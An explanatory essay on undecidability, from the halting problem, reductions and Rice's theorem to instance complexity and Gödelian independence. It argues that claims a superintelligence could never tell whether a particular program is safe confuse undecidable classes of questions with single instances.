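# Undecidable problems and answerable questions: how to judge claims that undecidability limits a reasoner

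## What an undecidability theorem says about problems, instances and algorithms

In computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can and cannot do, a problem is undecidable when no single algorithm answers every question that falls under it. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Logicians proved the first undecidability results in the 1930s, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every precise mathematical statement, whether it is true. David Hilbert had hoped for such a procedure. People now cite these theorems outside mathematics too, including in arguments about what artificial intelligence could work out and what anyone could establish about it.

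A typical claim is that a superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, could never tell whether a particular program is safe, because that is undecidable. Published arguments come close to this. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks his first question about one fixed system and one fixed safety property, but answers it with a theorem about a verifier that must handle an arbitrary program. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* reports a mathematical argument that perfect alignment, a guarantee that an AI system will act as people want, is impossible for any sufficiently general system. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, are more guarded.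 They call alignment undecidable for an "arbitrary" AI model, but add that one can list AIs with proven alignment, which engineers would build from a finite set of proven operations.

The word "that" in the sample claim could refer to the question about this program or to the infinite family of such questions about all programs. The difference matters because the theorems are about the family.

### Decision problems, instances and decision procedures

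A decision problem is an infinite class of yes-or-no questions of one form, such as "Is *n* a prime number?" for every whole number *n*. An instance is a single question from the class, with every input fixed, such as "Is 91 a prime number?" A decision procedure is a single algorithm that always stops and answers every instance correctly. Checking whether any smaller number above 1 divides *n* is a decision procedure for primality, even though it is slow. A decision problem is undecidable if no decision procedure exists for it.

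According to *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway*, an explainer for programmers, a program solves a decision problem only if it returns true on all the true inputs and false on all the false ones. A program that is right about all but one of infinitely many instances has not solved the problem, and neither has one that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. The explainer also describes a decidable question about programs, which is whether machine *M* finishes on input *x* within ten steps. A program can answer it by running *M* for ten steps and checking whether it has finished. Without the ten-step limit, the question becomes the halting problem, and no number of steps is guaranteed to be enough to answer it.

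### Why no program decides halting

Suppose someone offers a decision procedure for halting and calls it H. It takes the text of a program *p* and an input *x*, and it always stops with one of two verdicts, "halts" or "runs forever", and the verdict is always right. The text of a program is just a string of characters, so it can itself serve as an input, even to the same program. With H in hand, anyone can write this:

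```
program Q(p):
    if H(p, p) = "halts" then
        loop forever
    else
        stop
```

When Q runs on its own text, H(Q, Q) must return either "halts" or "runs forever". If it returns "halts", Q goes into its loop and never stops. If it returns "runs forever", Q stops immediately. H is wrong in both cases, so it is not a decision procedure for halting. The argument assumed nothing about how H works, so no other program is one either.

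This is a diagonal argument, a proof that takes any proposed solver and builds an input on which that solver fails. The name comes from a table with the programs listed down the side and their texts along the top. On the diagonal, where each program is paired with its own text, Q does the opposite of what that program does.

The version above follows Hamkins and Nenu (2024), *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*. Strachey (1965) gives an even shorter one. Christopher Strachey, a British computer scientist, heard a proof from Turing in a railway carriage in 1953, but forgot the details and was left with the uneasy feeling that it must be long or complicated. When he worked it out again, it fitted into a letter to a journal. His routine takes no input. It calls the supposed tester on itself, loops if the tester returns true, and returns if the tester returns false.

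Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which textbooks usually credit with the halting theorem, deserves only part of the credit. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in the paper and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Turing proved there that no procedure determines whether a program will keep producing digits forever, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar self-referential argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the phrase "halting problem" in print later that decade. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, divides the credit similarly. The printing result is closer to questions about safety than the halting result is.

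Q contains H, and this matters for the sample claim. A different candidate gets a different program, and nothing in the argument produces one program that every candidate fails on. Now suppose H is weaker than a decision procedure but sound, so it never gives a false answer but may run forever without giving one. On the pair (Q, Q), H must run forever, because either answer would be false. Q waits for H's answer, so Q never stops either. Anyone who knows that H is sound can follow these steps and conclude that Q runs forever on its own text, although H itself never gives that answer.

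### What running a program can and cannot confirm

Running a program will eventually prove that it halts, if it does, but can never prove that it runs forever. After a billion steps, the program may be about to stop or may never stop, and an observer can't tell which from the run alone.

Computer scientists call a problem semi-decidable when some procedure confirms every "yes" instance in finite time but may run forever on a "no" instance. The halting problem is semi-decidable, and the procedure is simply to run the program. (Readers will meet the same idea under other names. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto mention "recognizable" and "recursively enumerable".)

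No procedure can confirm every non-halting instance in the way that running a program confirms every halting one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* credits the following argument to the logician Emil Post (1944). If such a procedure existed, we could alternate its steps with those of the program itself. Every program either halts or does not, so eventually either the program would halt or the procedure would confirm that it never will. Together they would form a decision procedure for halting, and no such procedure exists.

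Post's argument rules out a procedure that confirms *every* non-halting instance, but many individual instances are easy to confirm. Hamkins and Nenu observe that a program caught in a repeating loop can be recognized, because the machine returns to exactly the same condition as before and can only repeat from there. The difficulty, they write, is with runs that go on forever without repeating, which we cannot recognize. That is true of such runs as a class, but single cases can still be easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) describes a machine that has only blank tape ahead of it and keeps moving right in search of a "1". It never repeats a condition exactly, since its reading head is over a new cell at each step, but a decent compiler could detect that it will never stop.

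The same encyclopedia entry has a harder example. Consider a machine that searches systematically for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and halts if it finds one. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. For more than three centuries, no mathematician could say whether this machine halts. Then Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, which means that the machine never halts. No run of the machine, however long, could have shown this. Wiles's proof was about numbers, not machines, and the halting problem remained undecidable after it.

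This also means that one can sometimes tell whether a program will halt without running it, contrary to a popular paraphrase of undecidability. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* calls the paraphrase wrong and points to whole categories of programs that are certain to halt because of the constraints under which people write them. It draws the more modest practical conclusion that finding out whether a program has some property takes time and mental effort, and may fail.

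### How undecidability spreads from one problem to another

Mathematicians usually prove a problem undecidable by reducing to it another problem already known to be undecidable. A reduction is a computable translation of one problem's instances into another's that preserves the answers. If problem A reduces to problem B, then a decision procedure for B also gives one for A, because any instance of A can be translated into an instance of B and decided there. So if A has no decision procedure, neither does B.

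Hamkins and Nenu also give a short example involving halting and printing. Given any program and input, we can write a new program that behaves identically, except that it prints a special character just before it would stop and at no other time. The new program prints the character if and only if the original halts. A procedure that decided printing would therefore decide halting, so printing is undecidable too.

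Now suppose "safe" has an equally definite meaning, say that a program never issues a certain forbidden command. Given a program *p* and an input *x*, we can write a program that runs *p* on *x* with all output suppressed and issues the command only if *p* stops. This program is unsafe exactly when *p* halts on *x*, so no algorithm correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, even for this crude notion of safety. Rice's theorem extends the result to a very broad family of properties of what programs compute. The sample claim therefore has a real theorem behind it. The asymmetry of the halting problem also carries over. Safety is harder to confirm than its absence, because running an unsafe program eventually exposes it, while running a safe program that never stops cannot show that it is safe.

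It is easy to get the direction of a reduction wrong. To show that a problem is undecidable, one translates the halting problem into it. Translating the problem into halting doesn't show this, because even very easy questions can be translated that way. For example, a program that stops if *n* is even and loops if *n* is odd turns the question of whether *n* is even into a halting question, without making it any harder. When an author remarks that some question about an AI system "amounts to" a halting question, the remark is not evidence of undecidability until the author says which way the translation runs and whether it covers a class of questions or a single one.

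### Turing on the word "unsolvable"

Turing saw that the vocabulary could easily mislead. In *Solvable and Unsolvable Problems* (1954), written for the popular science periodical *Science News*, he explains the subject entirely through puzzles. He begins with a sliding-square toy, which has a simple test of solvability, and moves on to what he calls substitution puzzles, for which he shows that no test exists.

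A substitution puzzle starts from a row of counters, here black (B) and white (W), together with a short list of permitted replacements. The player has to turn the given row into another. In one of Turing's examples the rules are that WBW may become B, and that BW may become WBBW. Can WBW become WBBBW? It can, in three moves:

WBW → WWBBW → WWBWBBW → WBBBW

The first two moves use the second rule and the last uses the first. WBB cannot become BW under the same rules, because neither rule ever lowers the number of black counters and BW has fewer than WBB. A player could also see this from the lack of a first move, since WBB contains neither WBW nor BW. The same count shows that WBBW cannot become BW, but here a player could not reach the answer by trying every position, because the second rule can lengthen the row without limit. The player needs an observation about the rules, such as the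 one about black counters.

Turing next argues that every kind of puzzle can be expressed as a substitution puzzle, including the task of proving a given theorem from given axioms. He admits that he cannot strictly prove this and calls it "something between a theorem and a definition". A systematic procedure is itself a puzzle, one that never allows more than one move and whose final position has a meaning. So if a systematic procedure existed for telling which puzzles come out, someone could write it as a substitution puzzle and apply it to its own rules.

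The proof then goes as it did for Q. Turing puts a set of rules in class I if every move is forced and the puzzle, started from the row of symbols that spells out its own rules, comes out with the result W. All other sets of rules are in class II. A procedure for telling which puzzles come out would let us construct a puzzle, K, that sorts rules into these classes, and we can have K end in B for class I and in W for class II. If K's own rules are in class I, then K applied to them must end in W, by the definition of the class, and also in B, because K ends in B for any rules in class I. If they are in class II, then K applied to them ends in W, and because K's moves are all forced, its rules must be in class I. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so there is no such K.

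Logicians express this by saying that the decision problem for substitution puzzles is unsolvable, which they shorten to "unsolvable problem". Turing thought the short form unfortunate. He wrote that it would be more natural to keep "unsolvable problem" for a puzzle that cannot be done, such as turning 1, 2, 3 into 2, 1, 3 by cyclic permutation, where the symbols may only move round in a ring. To "minimize confusion" he resolved to always say "unsolvable decision problems" and to call the individual cases puzzles. The question of whether his example puzzle can be done does have an answer, which is no.

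He then noted, in a remark that bears directly on the sample claim, that a decision problem "only arises when one has an infinity of questions to ask". "Is this apple good to eat?" and "Is this puzzle solvable?" each call for a single yes or no. A basket of apples needs only a finite list of answers, and that list would itself serve as the procedure, so the decision problem cannot be unsolvable. He added that a decision method for a class of puzzles also works for any subclass, and that if a subclass has no decision method then neither does the whole class. The converse is false, because a class with no decision method can have subclasses that do have one. For example, WBB and BW belong to a class with no decision procedure, but counting black counters settled them in one line.

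Narrowly defined classes of problems can also be undecidable. Turing lists several examples, including some particular puzzles with fixed rules. No single procedure can determine, for every starting position of such a puzzle, whether it can be solved. Even these puzzles have infinitely many possible starting positions.

Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited the article for a collection of Turing's papers, explains in his introduction that "unsolvable" has two senses. In the natural sense, an unsolvable problem is one "for which no solution can possibly be found". In the technical sense, it is a class of puzzles for which there is no decision procedure. Copeland calls it a confusion to think Turing showed that sorting substitution puzzles is unsolvable in the natural sense. With enough time, inventiveness and patience, he writes, mathematicians may always be able to establish whether any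 given puzzle has a solution. But nobody can, in the natural sense, find a procedure that sorts all the puzzles by rote.

The possibility Copeland raises would require mathematicians to keep finding new methods without end. If they settled every substitution puzzle by following one fixed algorithm, that algorithm would be the decision procedure that Turing ruled out. Nobody has shown that people or machines can keep finding new methods in this way. But the distinction between the two senses doesn't depend on it, because Turing's proof doesn't identify any puzzle that everyone must fail to settle. Whether there could be such a puzzle is a separate question about independent statements, which a given formal theory can neither prove nor refute. Someone who says that a superintelligence could never tell whether this program is safe is using the natural sense, but the theorem they cite in support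 holds in the technical sense.

A reader can ask these questions about the sample claim, in this order. Does the theorem concern every program, or the one that "this program" refers to? Could the answer for that one program still be impossible to prove? Is "safe" the sort of property to which Rice's theorem applies? Is the obstacle undecidability, or only the amount of computation required? Which programs are the hard ones, and who chose this one? The same questions apply to the published arguments that no one could verify or contain a superintelligent system, and to those that claim a limit on what such a system could work out.

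## Checking whether the claim is about every input or about one

In an exam, every student may get some question wrong even though no question defeats the whole class. The halting theorem has the same form. For every algorithm, there is an instance on which it fails, meaning that it gives a wrong answer or never gives one. People often hear something else, namely that there is an instance on which every algorithm fails. With *A* standing for algorithms and *x* for instances, the two statements are:

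- the theorem: ∀*A* ∃*x* (*A* fails on *x*)
- the swapped claim: ∃*x* ∀*A* (*A* fails on *x*)

The symbols ∀ and ∃ mean "for every" and "there is", and the two statements differ only in their order. In the theorem, *x* may depend on *A*, as Q depended on H, whereas the swapped claim requires a single *x* on which every algorithm fails. Someone who says that a superintelligence could never tell whether *this* program is safe is claiming that every method of judging that one program fails. They need something like the swapped claim, which the theorem doesn't establish.

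### One of two trivial programs is always right

The swapped claim is false for every instance of every decision problem, because one of two simple programs always answers the instance correctly. The program YES ignores its input and prints "yes", and the program NO ignores its input and prints "no". If the question is whether a particular program *p* halts, YES is correct if it does and NO is correct if it doesn't. McAllister (2007), in *The (infamous) Halting Problem*, a set of lecture slides for a discrete mathematics textbook, gives this argument directly after stating the halting theorem. He concludes that halting is decidable for any specific program, and adds that we may not know which of the two programs is correct.

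The argument proves that a correct program exists but doesn't show which one it is. Pérez-Acle describes an example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026). The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes, so it is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸ but have no proof, so nobody knows whether YES or NO is the correct answer about this program's safety.

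The swapped claim is still false when *A* ranges only over sound algorithms, which excludes YES because it is wrong about many other programs. Suppose one program answers "yes" on *p*, another answers "no" on *p*, and neither answers on any other input. One of the two is right about *p*, so it is sound and answers the question about *p*.

People usually want to claim that no one could have good reason to trust the right program. This claim is about knowledge or proof, neither of which appears in the halting theorem. It might be true of some question, but it needs a separate argument.

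### Runs of sevens in π

A problem with infinitely many inputs can be decidable even though nobody can identify a program that decides it. A standard example is determining, for each whole number *n*, whether the decimal expansion of π contains at least *n* sevens in a row. If π contains arbitrarily long runs of sevens, a program that always answers "yes" decides the problem. Otherwise there is a longest run, of some length *k*, and a program that answers "yes" when *n* is at most *k* and "no" when it is larger decides it. The problem is therefore decidable, but no one knows whether the always-"yes" program is correct or, if it isn't, which *k* to use.

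Computing more digits rules out some of the candidates. *A096761*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists a run of fifteen sevens starting at digit 46,970,519,777,308. If there is a longest run, it is therefore at least 15 digits long.

The argument works only with the words "at least." The encyclopedia entry records runs of *exactly* *n* sevens, and a run of exactly nine appears at position 24,658,601, before the first run of exactly eight, at 82,144,203. No one has ruled out that runs of exactly *n* exist for some large values of *n* and not for others, with no regular pattern. In that case, neither kind of program would work.

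L. E. J. Brouwer and Arend Heyting were intuitionists, mathematicians who accept that something exists only if they can construct it. They used unanswered questions about the digits of π as stock examples, such as whether the sequence 0123456789 ever occurs. That question had looked hopeless, but a long enough computation settled it. *Intuitionists need new examples* (Zach 2005) reports that the sequence first occurs at the 17,387,594,880th digit.

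An intuitionist would not agree that either YES or NO is right about an unsettled question, since nobody can say which. But even an intuitionist has to reject the swapped claim, because if YES is wrong about *p*, then *p* does not halt, so NO is right about it.

### Finite sets and the counting trick

The argument from YES and NO extends to any finite set of instances. For *N* programs, there are 2^*N* possible tables that mark each one "halts" or "never halts", and exactly one of them is correct. A program that looks up its answers in that table is a decision procedure for the set. The set of all programs shorter than a gigabyte therefore has a decision procedure, though no one could ever write the table down.

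Post (1944), in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems*, makes the same point about finite sets of numbers and notes its limit in a footnote. He writes that only the existence of a procedure is at issue, and that whether we can discover the set's members is "a question for a theory of proof". Turing's basket of apples was a finite set of this kind. So an author who applies an undecidability theorem to a finite list of systems has to explain how the infinite class enters the argument.

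The correct table for 1,000 programs holds 1,000 bits, one for each program, but ten bits are enough to determine it. Gasarch's *Gems in the Field of Bounded Queries* opens with this result, which Beigel, Hay and Owings found independently in the early 1980s.

Suppose a reliable source tells us that exactly 783 of the 1,000 programs halt. We can find out which ones by running all the programs in parallel, one step of each in turn, until 783 have stopped. This will eventually happen, and the other 217 must then run forever. So the only information we need is the number of programs that halt. That number lies between 0 and 1,000, which gives 1,001 possibilities. Since log₂ 1,001 is just under 10, 10 bits are enough to specify it.

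The ten bits can also come from ten answers to halting questions. "Do at least 500 of these programs halt?" is a halting question about a single program that runs all 1,000 and stops once 500 have stopped. Each answer halves the remaining range of possible counts. In general, *n* correct answers settle 2ⁿ − 1 programs, so ten are enough for 1,023.

The count has to be right. Gasarch gives the example of seven programs of which three halt. Someone who believes that four halt will wait forever for the fourth. If the count is too low, the procedure stops early and wrongly classifies a program that halts as one that never does.

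Even with the correct count, no algorithm can compute in advance how long the wait will be for every list of programs. Suppose an algorithm could take any list and return a number of steps within which every program on it that ever halts will have halted. We could then give it a list containing a single program, run that program for that many steps, and conclude that it never halts if it is still running. This would decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

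Without the count, an algorithm can still narrow down the possible patterns. It starts with the pattern in which none of the *N* programs halts and writes down a new pattern each time another program stops. This produces at most *N* + 1 of the 2^*N* possible patterns, and the last one is correct, but an observer can't tell whether the latest pattern is the last. Gasarch shows that, for any undecidable problem, no algorithm can reduce the maximum number of patterns from *N* + 1 to *N*.

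The limit is much stricter for a method that must always stop and output a list of candidates. No such method can correctly rule out even one of the 2^*N* patterns of halting and looping for every group of *N* programs. If one could, someone could write *N* programs that each run the method on the whole group and find the same ruled-out pattern. Each program would then halt or loop according to its own place in that pattern, so the group would behave in a way the method had ruled out.

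This is consistent with every group having a correct table. Different groups have different tables, and no single method works for all of the infinitely many groups.

### Building an instance that a sound solver misses

Undecidability does have something definite to say about a particular solver. Let S be a sound solver that confirms some programs as safe, where "safe" means never issuing a certain forbidden command, and gives no verdict on the rest. Consider this program:

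```
program D:
    run S on the text of D
    if S confirms that D is safe then
        issue the forbidden command
```

Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program refer to its own text in this way. As with Q and a sound H, a verdict from S that D is safe would be false, because it would cause D to issue the command. S therefore never confirms D, so D never issues the command and is a safe program that S fails to confirm.

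Pérez-Acle proves this for "checkable rulebooks", which count a program as safe only if it has a finite certificate that a machine can check. D consists of the checker plus a short wrapper, so a sound rulebook of *n* bits fails to certify a safe program that is a constant number of bits longer. He also built D for each of four actual sound certifiers, and none certified the program built for it.

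Anyone who knows that S is sound can tell that D is safe, so they can add a line to S that confirms D is safe. The new solver, S₁, is also sound and gets D right, but it misses a program D₁ built from S₁ in the same way. Adding a line for D₁ gives S₂, which misses D₂, and so on.

A single program could automate these repairs, confirming D, D₁, D₂ and every later program in the sequence. But that program is itself a sound solver, so the same construction produces a safe program that it fails to confirm. We can repair that solver too, and start again. Post wrote in 1944 that this process goes on "into the constructive transfinite" and is "essentially creative", since any mechanical way of carrying it out can be extended in the same way.

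The sequence has the same order of quantifiers as the theorem. Each solver misses some program, which a later solver gets right. This is why Turing could answer people who cited such results in 1950 as proof of a limit on machines. He replied that outdoing one machine does not mean outdoing all of them at once.

Post called a semi-decidable set *creative* if an algorithm can take any sound procedure for confirming non-members and produce a non-member that the procedure misses. The set of programs that halt is creative. Later logicians called the complement of such a set *productive*, so the set of programs that never halt is productive.

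Pérez-Acle gives a short proof that every sound rulebook misses infinitely many safe programs. If one missed only finitely many, someone could add those programs in a table, and the enlarged rulebook would confirm every safe program and no unsafe one, which no rulebook can do.

All of this depends on S being sound. The construction turns any solver S, sound or not, into a program D. If S confirmed everything, it would confirm D, and D would issue the forbidden command. Post noted that we have no general method for telling whether a proposed procedure is sound. An outsider's verdict on D is therefore only as well justified as the outsider's trust in S.

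Some undecidable problems can't be repaired by formula in this way. Post also constructed *simple* sets, which are semi-decidable and have infinitely many non-members, though any one sound procedure can confirm only finitely many of those non-members. This is about the worst case for a solver, but the swapped claim is still false, because for each non-member there is a sound procedure that has it stored in a table.

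### Measuring how hard one instance is

A one-line table can answer any single instance, so it is unclear what it could mean to call one instance hard. In *Instance Complexity* (1991; *Journal of the ACM*, 1994), Ko, Orponen and colleagues identified table look-up as the main difficulty in defining the hardness of a single instance. Nancy Lynch had earlier proposed *complexity cores*, infinite collections of instances on which every correct algorithm is slow for all but finitely many instances. The definition has to allow these exceptions because an algorithm can always store the answers to finitely many instances in a table. Lynch's notion therefore cannot be used to decide whether a single instance is hard.

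Ko and colleagues solved this by counting the length of the algorithm. Each table entry adds to that length, because it has to contain a description of the instance. Their main definition also limits running time, but Kummer's *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets* gives the version without a time limit, which is the one that matters for undecidability. For a given decision problem and programming language, this version considers all programs that stop on every input with "yes", "no" or "don't know", and whose "yes" and "no" answers are never wrong. The *instance complexity* of *x*, written ic(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest such program that answers "yes" or "no" on *x*.

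The instance complexity ic(*x*) is at most C(*x*) plus a constant, where C(*x*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. A never-wrong program can store the shortest description of *x* together with the answer, compare its input with *x*, and return "don't know" if they differ. ic(*x*) may also be far less than C(*x*). For example, a program with a million lines of patternless code may take many bits to describe, but if its first instruction is to stop, a very short checker that reads only the first instruction can determine that it halts.

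A problem is decidable exactly when ic(*x*) stays below some fixed number for every instance *x*. Ko and colleagues prove this for algorithms with a polynomial time limit, and the same proof works without the limit.

*If the problem is decidable, the measure is bounded.* A decision procedure is a never-wrong program that answers every instance. If its length is *c* bits, then ic(*x*) ≤ *c* for every *x*.

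*If the measure is bounded, the problem is decidable.* Suppose ic(*x*) ≤ *c* for every *x*. There are fewer than 2^(*c*+1) programs of at most *c* bits. Let *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ be the ones that always stop and are never wrong, though they may output "don't know". By assumption, for each instance, at least one of them gives a definite answer. A program that runs all *k* of them on its input and reports the first definite answer therefore always stops with a correct answer, so it decides the problem.

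The second half of the proof shows that a decision procedure exists, in the same sense that one of YES and NO is right, but it doesn't identify which short programs are never wrong.

Reading the result in reverse gives a true statement that comes close to the swapped claim. If a problem is undecidable, then for every length *c* there is an instance that no never-wrong program of at most *c* bits answers. In symbols, with *A* ranging over never-wrong programs that always stop:

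∀*c* ∃*x* ∀*A* of at most *c* bits (*A* does not answer *x*)

So a single instance can be beyond every solver in a class if the class has a limit on length. Someone who argues that a particular program is beyond a particular kind of reasoner could try to defend a claim of this form. They would have to state the limit and find an instance with a long enough description, since ic(*x*) cannot exceed C(*x*) by more than a constant. A program that fits in ten kilobytes can't be beyond all solvers up to a terabyte long, because a table entry for it takes little more than ten kilobytes.

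Some instances do come close to the maximum. Buhrman and Orponen (1996) proved in *Random Strings Make Hard Instances* that the halting problem has infinitely many instances for which no never-wrong program that answers the instance is much shorter than a table entry. Their examples come from random strings, which are strings that no shorter program prints. For a string *x*, let G(*x*) be a program that runs all programs shorter than *x* in parallel and halts if one of them prints *x*. If *x* is random, G(*x*) never halts.

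Suppose a never-wrong solver *s* confirmed that G never halts for a random string much longer than *s*. Then we could use *s* and a few extra bits to describe a string as "the first one more than *d* bits longer than *s* for which *s* confirms that G never halts". For a suitable *d*, this description is shorter than the string it picks out. But *s* is never wrong, so that string has no description shorter than itself, which is a contradiction. Therefore *s* can confirm the randomness only of strings at most slightly longer than *s*. As Buhrman and Orponen explain, random strings have no distinguishing features for a solver to use.

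One might expect every undecidable problem to contain instances like these. Orponen and his colleagues conjectured that every undecidable but semi-decidable problem does, and Kummer refuted the conjecture. He constructed such a problem in which ic(*x*) is never more than log₂ C(*x*) plus a constant. An instance whose shortest description takes a million bits then has a never-wrong solver of about 20 bits plus the constant. Kummer also proved that an undecidable problem can't do much better, since if ic(*x*) is at most log₂ C(*x*) − 1 for all but finitely many instances, the problem is decidable. So the word "undecidable" alone guarantees instances of unlimited complexity, but not instances for which looking up the answer is essentially the best method. (How often anyone meets a hard instance is another matter again.)

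Instance complexity also leaves out how to find the short program or come to trust it. The Goldbach program has low instance complexity because both the program and a table entry for it are short, but mathematicians still don't know which answer to put in the table.

### How to spot the error in a text

Some claims apply the word "undecidable", or a phrase such as "no algorithm can tell", to a single case, as in "Whether this system is safe is undecidable." A reader can check for this by asking what changes from one instance of the question to the next. If nothing changes because the question is only about this system, the undecidability theorem doesn't apply to the claim as worded.

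Careful explanations can also lead readers to make this mistake. The University of Waterloo's explainer *The Halting Problem* defines a problem as a yes-or-no question "that we ask of a particular input" and later describes undecidable problems as "questions for which there is no definable solution". Its proof is correct, and its examples make clear that the input varies. But a reader who remembers only those two phrases could easily conclude that there is a particular question no algorithm can answer.

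Words such as "any" and "arbitrary" can also make a claim ambiguous. "No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts" is true if it means that no algorithm handles all programs, but false if it means that there is a particular program no algorithm is right about. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* avoids the ambiguity by describing an algorithm that someone applies to an arbitrary program, so the algorithm is fixed first and must work for every program.

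Pérez-Acle's paper contains a slip of this kind, although its title has the quantifiers in the right order. He writes of the Goldbach program that "no rulebook can certify it unless the conjecture is proved". By his own definition, a rulebook with a single entry for that program certifies it, and that rulebook is sound if the conjecture is true, whether or not anyone has proved it. He needs the weaker claim that no rulebook *that anyone now knows to be sound* certifies the program. The added words change a false claim about all rulebooks into a true one about the present state of mathematics, which would stop being true if someone proved Goldbach's conjecture.

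Because safety is undecidable, no single algorithm correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, so any fixed method of checking will give a wrong answer, or none, on some of them. This does not support the claim that a superintelligence could never tell whether a particular program is safe. Whether a method fails on that program depends on both the program and the method.

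## Checking whether a particular question can be beyond proof

Someone who accepts that either YES or NO is the right answer for a program can still say that nobody will ever prove which. The relevant idea is independence. A statement is independent of a formal theory if the theory can neither prove nor refute it. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules exact enough for a machine to check whether a text is a proof. The standard theory for mathematics as a whole is ZFC, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory together with the axiom of choice. Peano arithmetic is a much weaker theory that covers only whole numbers.

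Logicians often call independent statements "undecidable", which makes them easy to confuse with undecidable problems. For example, Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, quotes a 1963 note in which Kurt Gödel wrote that in every consistent formal system with a certain amount of number theory "there exist undecidable arithmetic propositions". But an undecidable problem is an infinite class of questions, whereas an independent statement is a single one, and it is independent only of a particular theory, so another theory may prove it.

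### From an undecidable problem to an unprovable statement

A machine that can check proofs can also find them by going through all texts in order of length and keeping those that pass. Suppose a sound theory *T* proved every true statement of the form "*M* never halts". Searching *T*'s proofs would then eventually confirm every non-halting instance and, because *T* is sound, no halting one. By Post's argument, alternating this search with a run of *M* would decide halting. Since halting is undecidable, every sound theory fails to prove at least one true statement of the form "*M* never halts".

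*T* can't prove that this *M* halts either, because that is false and *T* is sound. The statement that *M* never halts is therefore independent of *T*. This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and it shows how the undecidability of an infinite class produces single statements that a given theory cannot settle. Pérez-Acle bases his result about rulebooks on the same fact, since a proof is one kind of checkable certificate. He adds that the rules he studies, such as never performing a forbidden operation, all have short and exact definitions in ordinary arithmetic but lack a checking procedure.

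The statement left unproved depends on the theory *T*. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, presents Gödel's result as a proof that there can never be a mathematical "theory of everything". This correctly implies that each theory leaves something out, without implying that the same statement is left out of every theory, which would be false. If *M* never halts, then Peano arithmetic with "*M* never halts" added as an axiom is a sound theory with a one-line proof of that statement. This theory is the counterpart of a table with a single entry, and it is no more helpful, because a person with no other reason to believe the axiom has no reason to believe the proof.

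A theory of this kind can fail to settle whether a machine halts only if the machine never halts. If *M* halts, a complete record of its run proves that it does, and even a weak theory of arithmetic is enough to check that record. The proof exists even if the record is too long for anyone to write down.

### A machine that looks for a contradiction in set theory

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem supplies an explicit example. It states that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Consider this program:

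```
program Z:
    for each text t, in order of length:
        if t is a ZFC proof that 0 = 1 then
            stop
```

Z runs forever if ZFC is consistent and halts if it is not. So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that Z never halts. If ZFC is also sound, it cannot prove that Z halts either, so whether Z halts is independent of ZFC.

A stronger theory settles whether Z halts. Set theorists often add to ZFC the axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets built below it satisfy every axiom of ZFC. Axioms that are all true of some collection of objects cannot contradict one another, so the enlarged theory proves that ZFC is consistent and that Z never halts.

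The same thing happens with weaker theories. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but ZFC can, because it proves that the whole numbers form a set in which Peano arithmetic's axioms hold. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a 372-state machine that searches for a contradiction in a theory that can express all of Peano arithmetic. ZFC can prove that this machine runs forever, but Peano arithmetic cannot. The page also lists a 493-state machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle, even with added axioms stating that certain very large cardinals exist. A still stronger theory would settle that machine, but it could not settle a machine that searches for a contradiction in the stronger theory itself.

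A proof from stronger axioms persuades only those who trust the axioms. Anyone who doubts that ZFC is consistent will not be reassured by a proof that assumes an inaccessible cardinal, since a contradiction in ZFC would also be a contradiction in the larger theory. Still, Z is a poor example of a question with an unknowable answer, because the argument that ZFC cannot settle Z assumes that ZFC is consistent, which is equivalent to assuming that Z never halts.

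It also matters that the theory is sound, not just consistent. If ZFC is consistent, then adding the axiom "Z halts" gives another consistent theory, because ZFC cannot refute the axiom. But the new theory proves that Z halts, which is false. The opposite error cannot occur in a consistent theory that can verify finite runs. If such a theory proved "*M* never halts" of a machine that does halt, it would also prove that *M* halts, and so contradict itself.

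### What a proof of independence gives away

Suppose a mathematician proves that "*M* never halts" is independent of Peano arithmetic, meaning that the theory can neither prove nor refute it. If *M* did halt, the record of its run would give a proof in Peano arithmetic that it halts, which would refute the statement. No such refutation exists, so *M* never halts. The proof of independence is therefore also a proof of the statement, though this argument uses only the half showing that the theory cannot refute it.

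This applies to Goldbach's conjecture, since a counterexample would be a single even number that anyone could check. The conjecture could be true but unprovable in the usual theories, though nobody could establish this without also establishing that the conjecture is true.

The continuum hypothesis, a famous independent statement, is different. It states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove it. Their results left open whether it is true, because no finite calculation could expose a counterexample. Some disputes about sets also do not affect halting questions. BusyBeaverWiki explains that, by a theorem of Joseph Shoenfield, any machine that ZFC proves non-halting can also be proved non-halting without the axiom of choice.

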